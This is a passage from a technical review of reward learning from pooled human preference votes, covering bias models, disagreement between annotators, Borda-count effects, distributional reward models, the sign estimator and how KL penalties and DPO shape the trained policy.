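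*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a much more general result. It describes a person as a reward function plus a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. It assumes the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer would reveal nothing new. Even so, every possible reward function fits the behaviour, because for any reward there is a planner that ignores it and produces the same behaviour anyway.

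The proof takes one line, and it is easy to dismiss such planners as contrived. Scientists usually deal with contrived explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore ask whether simplicity would pick out a sensible account of the person, measuring it by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. They find that it wouldn't, because these three accounts are all very simple:

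| What the planner does | What the reward is |
|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and acts as the person does | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |

We could explain a person's behaviour by saying that they want nothing, that they are perfectly rational or that they get everything exactly wrong. The program for each of these explanations needs little more than a description of the behaviour. Any other explanation that fits must also be enough to generate that behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter. Choosing by simplicity therefore favours these three.

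A believable account would be longer because it would have to include details of people's biases. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. The account would have to specify how much of each price was due to this effect, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue this part informally and present the conclusion as a conjecture.

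They also show that any account has an equally good opposite. If we reverse both the reward and the planner, so that the planner pursues whatever the original would have avoided, the behaviour stays the same and the program is about as long as before. Even a developer who had found the right account could not use simplicity to choose it over one in which the person wants the opposite.

All of this depends on using a reasonable programming language, since a language could be designed to make any account short. A more practical objection is that no developer would seriously consider the three accounts in the table. The weak assumption that people tend to pursue what they value is enough to rule out an account in which a person gets everything wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that such assumptions can help, and call them normative because behaviour alone can't justify them. People seem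 to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody else is being irrational.

But the weak assumptions don't settle the cases that matter in practice. Every row in the table of defaults describes a person who is more likely to choose an option the better it is, yet the rows lead to different conclusions about which answer is better. People's own judgments about rationality won't always settle such cases either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and other research in which people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument.

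### Assumptions that would separate them

The details of a person's behavior can make one explanation more plausible than another. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, consider somebody who sets off on the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut shop on the way and eats there instead. Giving in to temptation explains this easily. A fixed preference for either place doesn't explain it well, because someone who preferred donuts would probably have gone to a closer branch of the shop, and someone who preferred the cafe would probably have gone on to it.

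One model allows for people who may have false beliefs and may discount the future hyperbolically. Such a person might take \$100 today over \$110 tomorrow, but prefer \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30. The model infers a person's preferences, beliefs and degree of temptation together from the routes they take. When one person ate at the donut shop twice and at the cafe once, the model gave a probability of 0.59 that they preferred the cafe. A model without temptation inferred that they preferred donuts and treated the cafe visit as noise.

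A probability of 0.59 is not much better than even, and it depends on how much random noise the researchers allowed for. In a test with 120 people, participants also gave their highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. This shows that the model captures assumptions people ordinarily make, but not that those assumptions are right. The method also needs evidence of what the person set out to do, and a vote between two answers usually contains nothing comparable to the route.

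A developer who has only votes could try to change the temperature instead. Suppose one group of raters votes quickly and another has time to read carefully, and the extra time halves the temperature but leaves the defaults the same. In the example, support for A would fall from 60% to 35%. Lowering the temperature increases the effect of utility but not of the default, so votes always move towards the better answer, even if the original majority was wrong. If the developer knew that the temperature had halved, they could also work out how much better B is. A's lead in log-odds would fall from 0.39 to −0.61, and that change of 1 equals the utility gap.

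This would be worth trying, but it relies on several assumptions. If attention takes effort, the defaults may change when reading becomes easier. Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment with higher stakes suggests that extra pay might not lower the temperature. The method also assumes that care brings people closer to what they value. That seems right for spotting factual mistakes, but someone who thinks for a long time about which of two jokes is funnier may end up further from their real reaction.

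### When the model of the chooser is wrong

Developers can't avoid making assumptions about bias, so it matters how much a slightly wrong assumption distorts the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan found in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2023) that a small bias of the worst possible form can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. But under conditions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person.

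The Bradley-Terry formula helps explain how both can be true. A lead of 4.6 predicts 99% of the votes and a lead of 6.9 predicts 99.9%, so an error of 0.9 percentage points changes the inferred lead by 2.3. The same error near 50% changes it by about 0.04. A moderate error about the defaults themselves has moderate consequences. In the example, a developer who thought the defaults favoured A by three to one, when the true ratio was four to one, would infer that B was better by 0.71 instead of 1. A developer who assumed no bias would rank A above B.

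An option the person never notices is an extreme case. Its default is zero, so they won't choose it however good it is. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging made it the only one they noticed. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

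Freedman and colleagues simulated errors of this kind in small grid worlds where a robot had to learn how bad it was to cross lava. Most of the errors didn't affect how well the robot then performed, but a few made it perform much worse. In one test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and so overlooked a route that avoided the lava by stopping elsewhere. The robot inferred that the person had rejected the safer route, and learned a badly wrong reward. In the worst cases, the person's best available choice looks to the robot like the worst one they could have made, so the robot infers the opposite of what they want. This is less likely when annotators compare two answers, since they see both, but an annotator who stops reading halfway through a long answer never considers how it ends.

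Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested whether developers could keep the Boltzmann rule and just choose a better value for $\beta$. They estimated $\beta$ by telling people what reward to pursue and seeing how well they did. In simulations, estimating $\beta$ improved learning from demonstrations by people who were short-sighted or who focused too much on the most intense moments, but not by people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Even where it helped, a learner given the exact bias often did much better. In a small study with seven real users, it helped with demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult to give, but not with comparisons, which users already got nearly right.

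Ghosal and colleagues recommend using a low estimate of $\beta$ when its value is uncertain, because a learner that assumes people are too rational will give too much weight to their mistakes. Suppose somebody picks an option whose reward is 1 lower than the alternative's. If the learner assumes that $\beta$ is 1, this mistake has a probability of 27%, so it is unsurprising. If the learner assumes that $\beta$ is 10, the probability is about one in 22,000, so it will probably conclude that the chosen option was better.

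Adjusting $\beta$ for everyone can't correct a majority that favours the worse of two answers, because this only rescales the learned reward. A lower $\beta$ helps only if the learner has other evidence, such as the person's other choices or a prior belief about which rewards are likely.

### Learning from a known bias

A developer who knows the defaults can easily correct for them by adding $\log q(A) - \log q(B)$ to the difference in scores when predicting each vote. The reward model then learns only what the defaults don't explain. In the example, A's lead of 0.39 minus its default advantage of 1.39 leaves B ahead by 1, as it should be. The same method would work for typicality if developers had a reliable value for $\alpha$ and agreed that all of the effect was bias. *Verbalized Sampling* mentions existing methods that adjust reward models for the length and style of answers.

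In *Human Irrationality: Both Bad and Good for Reward Inference* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan found in simulations that a learner could infer more about the reward from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one, if it knew the bias. They simulated biases by altering the calculation that a rational planner would use. Treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy gave much worse results than modelling the bias correctly.

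A biased person's choice between two answers can reveal more than a perfectly rational person's, which reveals only which answer is better. Suppose somebody sticks with the familiar option A unless B is better by at least 5. If the developer knows this, a choice of B shows that the gap is at least 5.

A known bias also helps when choices are noisy but nearly unanimous. Without bias, 98% of people choose B if it is better by 4, and 95% if it is better by 3. A default that favoured A by 55 to 1 would lower these figures to 50% and 27%, which are much easier to distinguish. When B is better by 4, each vote would carry about 14 times as much information about the gap. But a developer who didn't know about the bias would conclude from the 50% split that the two answers were equally good.

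Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, propose a method for when the developer can recognise a bias but can't measure its size. A language model looks at each comparison and estimates the probability $D$ that the annotator's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The method then gives that comparison its own value of $\beta$:

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

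where $\theta$ is the level of suspicion at which $\beta$ falls to a half and $k$ controls how sharply it falls. A choice that looks biased gets a $\beta$ near 0 and has little influence on the reward. The estimate depends on what the annotator chose as well as on the question, so a sensible answer to a misleading question still counts.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on questions designed to bring out biases. One is the Linda problem, in which people read about a politically active woman and tend to say that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. The larger of the two datasets had about 29,000 test cases covering 29 biases. They simulated annotators by labelling the biased answer as preferred in a fixed proportion of cases. They then trained a reward model on these labels, used it to train a language model, and measured how often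 the language model answered correctly. Before this training, the language model was right 42% of the time.

| Biased labels for each correct one | Correct answers with $\beta$ fixed at 1 | Correct answers with varying $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 83% |
| 3 | 2% | 68% |
| 5 | 2% | 54% |

Varying $\beta$ between votes can overcome a biased majority, which no single fixed value can do. When two answers have equal scores, each vote pushes the scores apart in proportion to its $\beta$. If three people vote for A because of a bias and one votes for B, B will score higher as long as the $\beta$ of each biased vote is less than a third of the $\beta$ of the other vote. With a $\beta$ of 0.1 for each biased vote and 1 for the other, the learned reward puts B ahead by about 1.6. If all four votes had a $\beta$ of 1, A would lead by about 1.1.

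This is a way of weighting votes, and it doesn't describe how anyone chooses. In the last example, the formula gives a vote for B a probability of 84% and a vote for A a probability of 46%, which add up to 130%. The learned gap of 1.6 therefore depends on the weights and doesn't estimate how much better B is.

The results also depend heavily on how well the language model detects the biases. For 21 types of bias, it identified the more biased answer more than 85% of the time, and the share of correct answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed $\beta$. For the four types where it was right less than 55% of the time, the method made almost no difference. Horter and colleagues also used a small set of labelled examples to correct the detector's systematic errors, and chose $k$ and $\theta$ to separate correct answers from biased ones. They could do this because every question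 had an answer that the dataset treated as correct or least biased.

Most comparisons of chatbot answers have no correct choice. If the detector attributes an annotator's choice of a warm, familiar reply to bias, it may overrule a preference the annotator really holds. Horter and colleagues acknowledge this risk of paternalism, and reply that they reinterpret choices only where psychologists have long found that people choose less rationally. That is a good defence in the Linda problem, where the popular answer breaks a rule of probability, but it is much weaker for typical text, because nobody has shown that preferring a familiar style is a mistake.

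## Choices pooled from people who disagree

Developers usually combine votes from many people and train the reward model on them without identifying who cast each vote. If 60% of the votes favour A over B, everyone may be wavering and choosing A six times out of ten, or 60% of people may always choose A and the other 40% always B. The reward model scores A 0.41 higher than B in both cases.

Asking the same people again would show whether a split vote comes from wavering or disagreement. People who waver would repeat their answer 52% of the time, while people with firm views would always repeat it. But annotators normally judge each pair only once. The experiments on repeated choices suggest that real votes contain some wavering as well as disagreement.

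### Hot, lukewarm and iced coffee

Suppose two groups of equal size choose between hot, lukewarm and iced coffee by Luce's rule. One group loves hot coffee and the other loves iced.

| | Hot | Lukewarm | Iced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the hot-coffee group | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Weights of the iced-coffee group | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| Average of the two distributions | 45.5% | 9% | 45.5% |
| One Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pooled votes | 33.5% | 33% | 33.5% |

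The hot-coffee group picks hot over lukewarm 91% of the time (0.90 / 0.99), and the iced-coffee group does so 10% of the time (0.01 / 0.10). Hot therefore gets 50.5% of the pooled votes against lukewarm. By symmetry, iced also gets 50.5% against lukewarm, and hot and iced split their votes evenly. A Bradley-Terry model fits these near-ties by giving all three drinks almost the same weight.

A single person whose own distribution was the average in the table would behave very differently, picking hot over lukewarm 83% of the time. The two calculations are

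$$\frac{0.90 + 0.01}{(0.90 + 0.01) + (0.09 + 0.09)} = 0.83 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{0.90}{0.99} + \frac{0.01}{0.10}\right) = 0.505$$

One averages the weights and then compares the drinks, while the other lets each group compare the drinks and then averages the votes.

The fitted model also predicts the pooled votes perfectly, so checking its fit wouldn't reveal a problem. People who hardly care about the temperature of their coffee would produce exactly the same votes.

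How bad this is depends on what the developer wants to recover. If the target is the average distribution, 33% for lukewarm is far too high. But if the logarithms of the weights are utilities that we can compare between people, the average utility is −2.36 for both hot and iced and −2.41 for lukewarm. These averages are close because everyone finds lukewarm tolerable, while half the population hates each of the others. The fitted scores also put lukewarm slightly behind, which is the right ranking under this assumption.

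### Simulated annotators who disagree

Dumoulin and colleagues ran a larger version of the coffee example. They split the two-humped distribution from their single-rater simulation between two annotators, one who liked iced coffee and one who liked hot. For each comparison, the simulation picked an annotator at random, with probabilities of 40% and 60%, and didn't record which. A model trained as if there were a single annotator missed both humps and favoured lukewarm coffee, which neither annotator enjoyed.

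Their language-model experiment replaced temperature with sentence length. They paired the long-sentence annotator described earlier with one trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens, and both chose by the length-normalised rule. A model trained on the annotators' pooled votes produced medium-length sentences much more often than either annotator would have. When the votes came from one annotator whose distribution was an equal mixture of the two, the trained model correctly produced mostly short and long sentences.

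In the coffee simulation, Dumoulin and colleagues recovered both annotators' tastes without knowing who had cast which vote. They trained two copies of the model together and assumed that each vote came from one of two people. The same approach failed in the language-model experiment, and it requires the developer to know the number of groups in advance. It also works only if a single Bradley-Terry model can't fit the pooled votes. With only three drinks, a single model fits the votes perfectly, so no method could recover the groups from them.

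### The Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat disagreement as one kind of hidden context, which is anything that affects a vote but is missing from the reward model's input. This could be the annotator's identity, their mood, or whether they were told to judge helpfulness or safety. Their framework therefore uses the same mathematics for one annotator's wavering and for disagreement between annotators.

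They prove that with hidden context, reward learning ranks options by a voting rule called the Borda count. The rule usually gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks below it. Here, an option's score is its average share of the votes across its comparisons with the other options. The result assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any option any score.

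The proof looks at the point where the loss is lowest. Changing any single score there can't reduce the loss, which requires

$$\sum_{y \neq x} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_x - r_y)}} = \sum_{y \neq x} P(x \text{ over } y) \quad \text{for every option } x$$

The left side adds up the vote shares that the model predicts for $x$, and the right side adds up the shares $x$ actually won. Raising $r_x$ raises every term on the left, so an option with a higher score must have won more votes in total. The model matches each option's total even when it can't match the individual comparisons.

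The ranking of two options can therefore depend on which other options are offered. Suppose the coffee comparisons also include salted coffee, with a weight of 0.001 in both groups. Lukewarm beats salted in 99% of comparisons, but hot beats salted in only 95%, because the iced-coffee group dislikes hot coffee almost as much as salted. Lukewarm now wins 66.0% of its comparisons on average, while hot and iced win 65.3% each, so adding salted coffee has moved lukewarm from last place among the original three to first.

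The Borda count also helps explain the lukewarm result in the larger simulation. If we ignore the noise in each annotator's votes, the iced-coffee lover's favourite temperature wins 70% of its pooled comparisons, the hot-coffee lover's wins 80%, and the temperature halfway between them wins 75%. Because these win rates are so close, the fitted model spreads its probability over the whole range instead of forming two peaks.

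Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on users' votes makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly improves its answers for most users but harms those who need the money. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from hearing about the grant and 20% gain 10. Mentioning it raises average utility by 1.2, but users vote against it four to one.

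Each person's contribution to an option's Borda count is the share of other options that they rank below it. If a student who needs the grant moves advice about it from the bottom of their list to the top, their contribution changes by the same amount whether the advice is worth 10 units to them or 1,000. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring the strength of preferences can also be a protection, since following the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

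They prove that the learned ranking does match average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent between options and have the same distribution for each, apart from some unusual cases. The condition fails when some answers are more divisive than others. Suppose opinions on A vary widely, but nearly everyone agrees that B is better than C:

| Comparison | Share choosing the first |
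|---|---|
| A over B | 51% |
| A over C | 60% |
| B over C | 90% |

A wins both of its comparisons, but its shares add up to only 1.11, against 1.39 for B, so a Bradley-Terry model scores B 0.41 higher than A. This can happen even when the majority in every pair favours the option with the higher average utility.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that any other way of processing the pairwise votes would also give the wrong ranking for some population, much as sufficiently skewed noise can mislead a researcher about one person. They also point out that people can gain by voting dishonestly under a Borda count. An annotator who wants A to finish first could vote against B in every comparison, even when they prefer B to the alternative.

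### Learning a distribution of scores

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. In one version, the reward model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each answer and predicts votes by

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

This is Thurstone's model with a separate noise level for each answer. Another version divides the scores into evenly spaced levels and learns a probability for each level. A high standard deviation for an answer suggests that something hidden is affecting the votes on it.

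A synthetic test used options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility equaled its number. Above 0.8, its utility was either twice its number or zero, with equal probability, so its average utility still equaled its number. An ordinary reward model gave its highest scores to options just below 0.8. This matches the Borda count, since option 0.79 wins 89% of its comparisons and option 0.9 wins only half. The distributional model correctly gave the options above 0.8 a wide spread of scores.

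For a more realistic test, Siththaranjan and colleagues used an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged half the comparisons on helpfulness and the other half on harmlessness. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, without labels showing which criterion applied. They tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

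| Reward model | Training data | Scored the harmful answer higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness only | 52% | 73% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness only | 4% | 50% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25% | 68% |
| Distributional, ranked by average score | Both | 32% | 66% |
| Distributional, ranked by its lowest 1% of scores | Both | 13% | 66% |

The distributional model in the table is the one with evenly spaced levels. The improvement came from ranking each answer by a score near the bottom of its range, which penalises answers that please one set of judges and appal another. Learning a distribution didn't reduce the problem by itself. The experiment tested only the reward models' scores and didn't train a chatbot on them.

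Caution of this kind would make the Pell Grant example worse. Information about the grant also divides people, and the low end of its range comes from students who don't need it and are annoyed by it. A developer has to know why an answer is divisive before deciding whether to avoid it. The speaker in *Preference Learning in Alignment*, a talk about this research, therefore says the method is mainly useful for detecting hidden context, so that developers know when to look at their data more carefully.

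The method can't determine the standard deviations in the original coffee example, because all three pairs are close to 50% and any set of standard deviations fits the votes. Adding salted coffee would help, because the 95% and 99% results imply that opinions vary more about hot coffee than about lukewarm coffee. But the same spread of scores could come from individuals who change their minds, so the method still wouldn't show whether there were two groups.

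### The sign estimator

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, try to recover only the ranking of options by average utility. They assume that people's utilities deviate symmetrically from the average, so for every kind of person who likes some options more than average, an equally common kind likes them less by the same amount. In each pair, most people then always choose the option with the higher average utility, just as one person usually chooses the option they prefer when the noise in their choices is symmetric.

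The cross-entropy loss can still get the ranking wrong under this assumption, as it does in the example with the divisive answer A, because it also fits the sizes of the majorities. The sign estimator uses a loss that counts only the votes that disagree with the ranking. In that example, it would put A above B and B above C, since most votes favor the higher-ranked answer in each pair. Its scores show which option is better on average, but not by how much.

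Aouad and colleagues also show that the usual loss learns a weighted average of people's preferences if utilities are weighted sums of features and the differences in features between answers follow a normal distribution. Each person's weight is the average of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is their probability of choosing one answer over the other. $p(1-p)$ is 0.24 for somebody who chooses an answer 60% of the time and 0.09 for somebody who chooses it 90% of the time. A person's influence therefore levels off as their preferences get stronger, instead of growing in proportion.

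A test of the sign estimator used 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each person would be to prefer one chatbot answer to another, for 43,834 pairs. The ordinary method disagreed with the population's average utility on about 13% of pairs, and the sign estimator on less than 8%. The sign estimator also beat a method that used the simulated people's identities to sort them into groups. The simulated preferences didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the estimator can tolerate some departure from it. The same result with real annotators would be more convincing, since a language model may misjudge how much people disagree.

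The new loss is harder to minimise, because a small change in the scores usually doesn't change any predicted vote. Aouad and colleagues use a smooth approximation that gradually gets sharper during training. Their bound on the error also shrinks only with the cube root of the number of votes, so halving the bound takes about eight times as many votes.

The sign estimator doesn't help when the majority is wrong. Aouad and colleagues show how badly the ordinary method can fail when 70% of people slightly prefer one option and 30% strongly prefer the other. The sign estimator would make the same mistake, and a chatbot trained with it would also learn not to mention the Pell Grant.

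### When no set of scores fits

Pooled votes can also form a cycle, even when each person's ranking is consistent. Suppose one-third of people rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds then choose A over B, two-thirds B over C, and two-thirds C over A. To match these votes, a Bradley-Terry model would have to score A 0.69 above B, B 0.69 above C, and C 0.69 above A, which is impossible. Its best fit gives all three the same score.

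If the symmetry assumption behind the sign estimator were true, majorities would never form a cycle, because each majority would favor the answer with the higher average utility. A clear cycle in the data is therefore evidence against that assumption. The average utilities would still rank the answers, but we couldn't infer that ranking from the majorities.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study how cycles interact with what a reward model can perceive. A reward model first turns an answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and then computes a score from it. If two answers have the same embedding, they must get the same score. Dong and colleagues split the model's excess loss, which is its loss beyond that of a perfect predictor of the pooled votes, into two parts:

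- The embedding loss is the cost of treating different answers as identical.
- The agreement cost is the cost of having to explain the votes that remain visible with a single set of scores.

In the example, three answers form a cycle like the one above. An embedding that can't distinguish A from C hides the cycle. B wins two-thirds of its votes against one of them and one-third against the other, so on average it ties with the merged pair, and giving all three answers equal scores fits the merged votes perfectly. All the excess loss is then embedding loss. An embedding that distinguishes all three answers has no embedding loss, but no set of scores can fit the cycle exactly, so all the excess loss is agreement cost. In both cases, the excess loss is 0.057 per comparison of two different answers.

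More generally, Dong and colleagues assume that each richer embedding keeps every distinction made by the simpler ones, and that the scores don't imply more lopsided votes than the embedding shows. Under these assumptions, they prove a lower bound on each part of the excess loss. As the embedding gets richer, the lower bound on the embedding loss can only fall, while the lower bound on the agreement cost can only rise. In experiments on synthetic data and on people's preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the two parts moved in these directions, and their total was often lowest for an embedding of intermediate size.

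A reward model with a richer embedding can always ignore the extra detail and give the same scores as before, so with unlimited data and perfect fitting, its lowest possible loss can't be higher. The intermediate minimum therefore doesn't show that reward models should represent less detail. It presumably comes from limited data, imperfect fitting or the restriction on the scores. The decomposition shows that a better embedding can't remove the part of the loss that comes from forcing people who disagree into a single ranking.

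### Recording who voted

Labelling each vote with the annotator's identity would solve part of the problem. In the coffee example, suppose each person makes two choices, hot against lukewarm and lukewarm against iced. Among those who choose hot over lukewarm, 82% choose lukewarm over iced. If everyone were nearly indifferent, as the pooled model implies, the figure would be about 50%. Two labelled votes per person are therefore enough to show that the groups exist. Dumoulin and colleagues suggest training on annotator identities, or on characteristics such as age and location if these predict how people's preferences divide.

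A coffee machine that has learned its customers' tastes can serve each of them what they like. But some decisions affect many people at once, such as who should receive a donated kidney, and a developer who knows exactly how people disagree still has to combine their preferences. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study this problem for people whose utilities are weighted sums of known features. They show how to find the system with the highest average utility, with or without a limit on the harm to any one person or group.

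They also look for ways of combining preferences that, unlike the Borda count, give nobody a reason to lie. One is to pick a participant at random and do what that person likes best. If the coffee drinkers had to share one pot, this method would make it hot half the time and iced the other half, but never lukewarm. Averaging the two groups' distributions would make it lukewarm 9% of the time, and sampling from the pooled Bradley-Terry model would do so 33% of the time.

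## What a trained model does with the reward: maximise or sample

A reward model only scores answers, so how often a trained system gives each answer also depends on the training objective. In the three-answer example, the votes follow the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the logarithms of those weights are a valid set of scores: −0.51 for A, −1.20 for B and −2.30 for C. With these scores, one objective trains the system to always give A, while another trains it to give A, B and C in the same proportions as the votes.

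The simplest objective is to maximise the average score of the policy's answers. That average is highest when the policy always gives A, however small A's lead, because giving B or C at all lowers it. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that if 51% of people preferred one answer and 49% the other, a policy that maximised the reward exactly would never give the second.

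### The optimum under a KL penalty

Developers rarely maximise the reward alone, because a policy that moves far from ordinary text can find nonsense that the reward model happens to score highly. They subtract a KL penalty. Write $\pi(y)$ for the probability that the policy gives answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for the reference policy's probability, and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty (not the rationality parameter from earlier). The objective is

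$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

A person who finds deciding effortful maximises the same expression, with $\beta$ as the temperature and the reference policy as the default. The optimum is therefore the default-weighted rule derived earlier:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}}$$

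The table applies this to the example, with two different reference policies.

| Reference (A/B/C) | $\beta$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 10 | 36% | 34% | 30% |
| Equal thirds | 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Equal thirds | 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 20/20/60 | 10 | 23% | 21% | 56% |
| 20/20/60 | 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 20/20/60 | 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

A strong penalty keeps the policy near the reference, and a weak one makes it give A almost every time. If the reference gives each answer a third of the time and $\beta = 1$, the policy reproduces the raters' distribution exactly. The other reference is three times as likely to produce C as B, so with the same $\beta$ the policy gives B and C equally often, even though raters chose B over C three times in four.

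The policy therefore matches $p$ exactly only if the reference is uniform and the penalty has the right strength. No usable language model is uniform, since a uniform distribution over strings of text is nearly all gibberish. If raters choose in proportion to $p^\gamma$, a uniform reference gives a policy proportional to $p^{\gamma/\beta}$. This matches $p$ only when $\beta = \gamma$, and the votes don't determine $\gamma$. If raters also favour typical text, the reference affects the policy twice, through the penalty and through the reward.

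Dumoulin and colleagues cite an earlier result that training with a KL penalty is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence between the policy and the distribution in the formula above. So a developer who uses the penalty is already training a sampler, but it usually samples from a different distribution than the raters do.

When $\beta$ is below 1, that distribution exaggerates majorities. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives the example of two synonyms that a person likes about equally, and argues that the optimal policy would use one of them nearly all the time. Whether it would depends on how close the votes are. With a uniform reference and $\beta = 0.1$, a 60–40 split becomes 98–2, but a 52–48 split only becomes 69–31, and a tie stays a tie. If the reference favours one of two tied synonyms, the policy will favour it to the same degree.

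### Picking the best of several answers

Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy further. In best-of-n, they draw $n$ answers from the reference and return the one with the highest score. This returns A whenever A is among the draws, which happens with probability $1 - (1 - \pi_{\text{ref}}(A))^n$, and returns C only if every draw is C.

| Answers drawn from equal thirds | A | B | C |
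|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 4 | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| 16 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The formula contains the reference and $n$, and the scores matter only through their ranking. Scores of 3, 2, 1 and scores of 100, 2, 1 therefore give the same table. With a KL penalty, $\beta = 1$ and a reference of equal thirds, a trained policy would give A 67% of the time in the first case and practically always in the second. Order consistency is enough for best-of-n, so errors in the gaps between scores do no harm if they preserve the ranking.

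For the same reason, best-of-n can't reproduce the raters' distribution except by coincidence. It treats a 51–49 vote and a 99–1 vote identically. To match the raters, a developer could draw the same candidates and choose among them with probability proportional to $e^{r(y)}/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. This would get close with enough candidates, but it again requires accurate gaps between rewards.

### Direct preference optimisation under Luce's rule

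Instead of a separate reward model, direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses $\beta \log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ as the score of each answer, and adjusts the policy until these scores predict the votes. If raters follow Luce's rule with distribution $p^*$, the best-fitting score is $\log p^*(y)$ plus a constant, by the same argument as for an ordinary reward model. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives Dumoulin and colleagues' result:

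$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\; p^*(y)^{1/\beta}$$

This is the KL-penalised optimum again, with $\log p^*$ as the reward, so every row of the first table applies to DPO too. Dumoulin and colleagues confirmed the formula using a simulated rater whose distribution has two humps. They started from a distribution with a single wide hump in the middle and trained with $\beta$ at 1, 4 and 16. Each time they got the predicted blend of the starting distribution and the rater's.

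Whether the blend is a failure depends on how the raters chose. With the 20/20/60 reference and $\beta = 1$, DPO gives 50/25/25. If raters follow Luce's rule, their distribution is 60/30/10 and DPO has not recovered it. But suppose they weight each answer by its probability in their own distribution divided by its probability in the reference. A rater whose distribution is 50/25/25 would then give A, B and C weights of 0.5/0.2, 0.25/0.2 and 0.25/0.6, which are in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1. These weights produce the same votes, but now DPO has recovered the rater's distribution exactly. Dumoulin and colleagues suggest that raters might behave like this if they express only improvements on text that is already fluent.

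They also describe a variant of DPO whose optimum under Luce's rule is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\alpha}\,(p^*)^{\alpha}$. The optimum matches the raters' distribution at $\alpha = 1$, regardless of the reference model. In the example, setting $\alpha = 0.5$ gives 41/29/29, which is halfway between the reference and rater distributions on a logarithmic scale.

All these results assume unlimited votes. With few votes, DPO can behave much worse. If the data contain a single comparison of A and B, which A won, the loss keeps falling as the odds of A over B grow, however large those odds become. *Beyond RLHF* cites a proof that DPO can end up with a degenerate distribution, and attributes this to the lack of an explicit penalty.

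### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues argue that KL-penalised training is biased even if the reward model is perfect. For two answers at $\beta = 1$, the policy's odds are the reference's odds multiplied by the raters' odds. Suppose 70% of raters prefer A to B, but the reference is 99 times as likely to produce B. The odds of A against B are then $(1/99) \times (7/3)$, or about 0.024, so the policy produces A only 2.3% of the time. When the reference is this lopsided, one side's preferences can have almost no effect on the policy, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse. They are mainly worried about minorities, but in this example the majority's preference has little effect.

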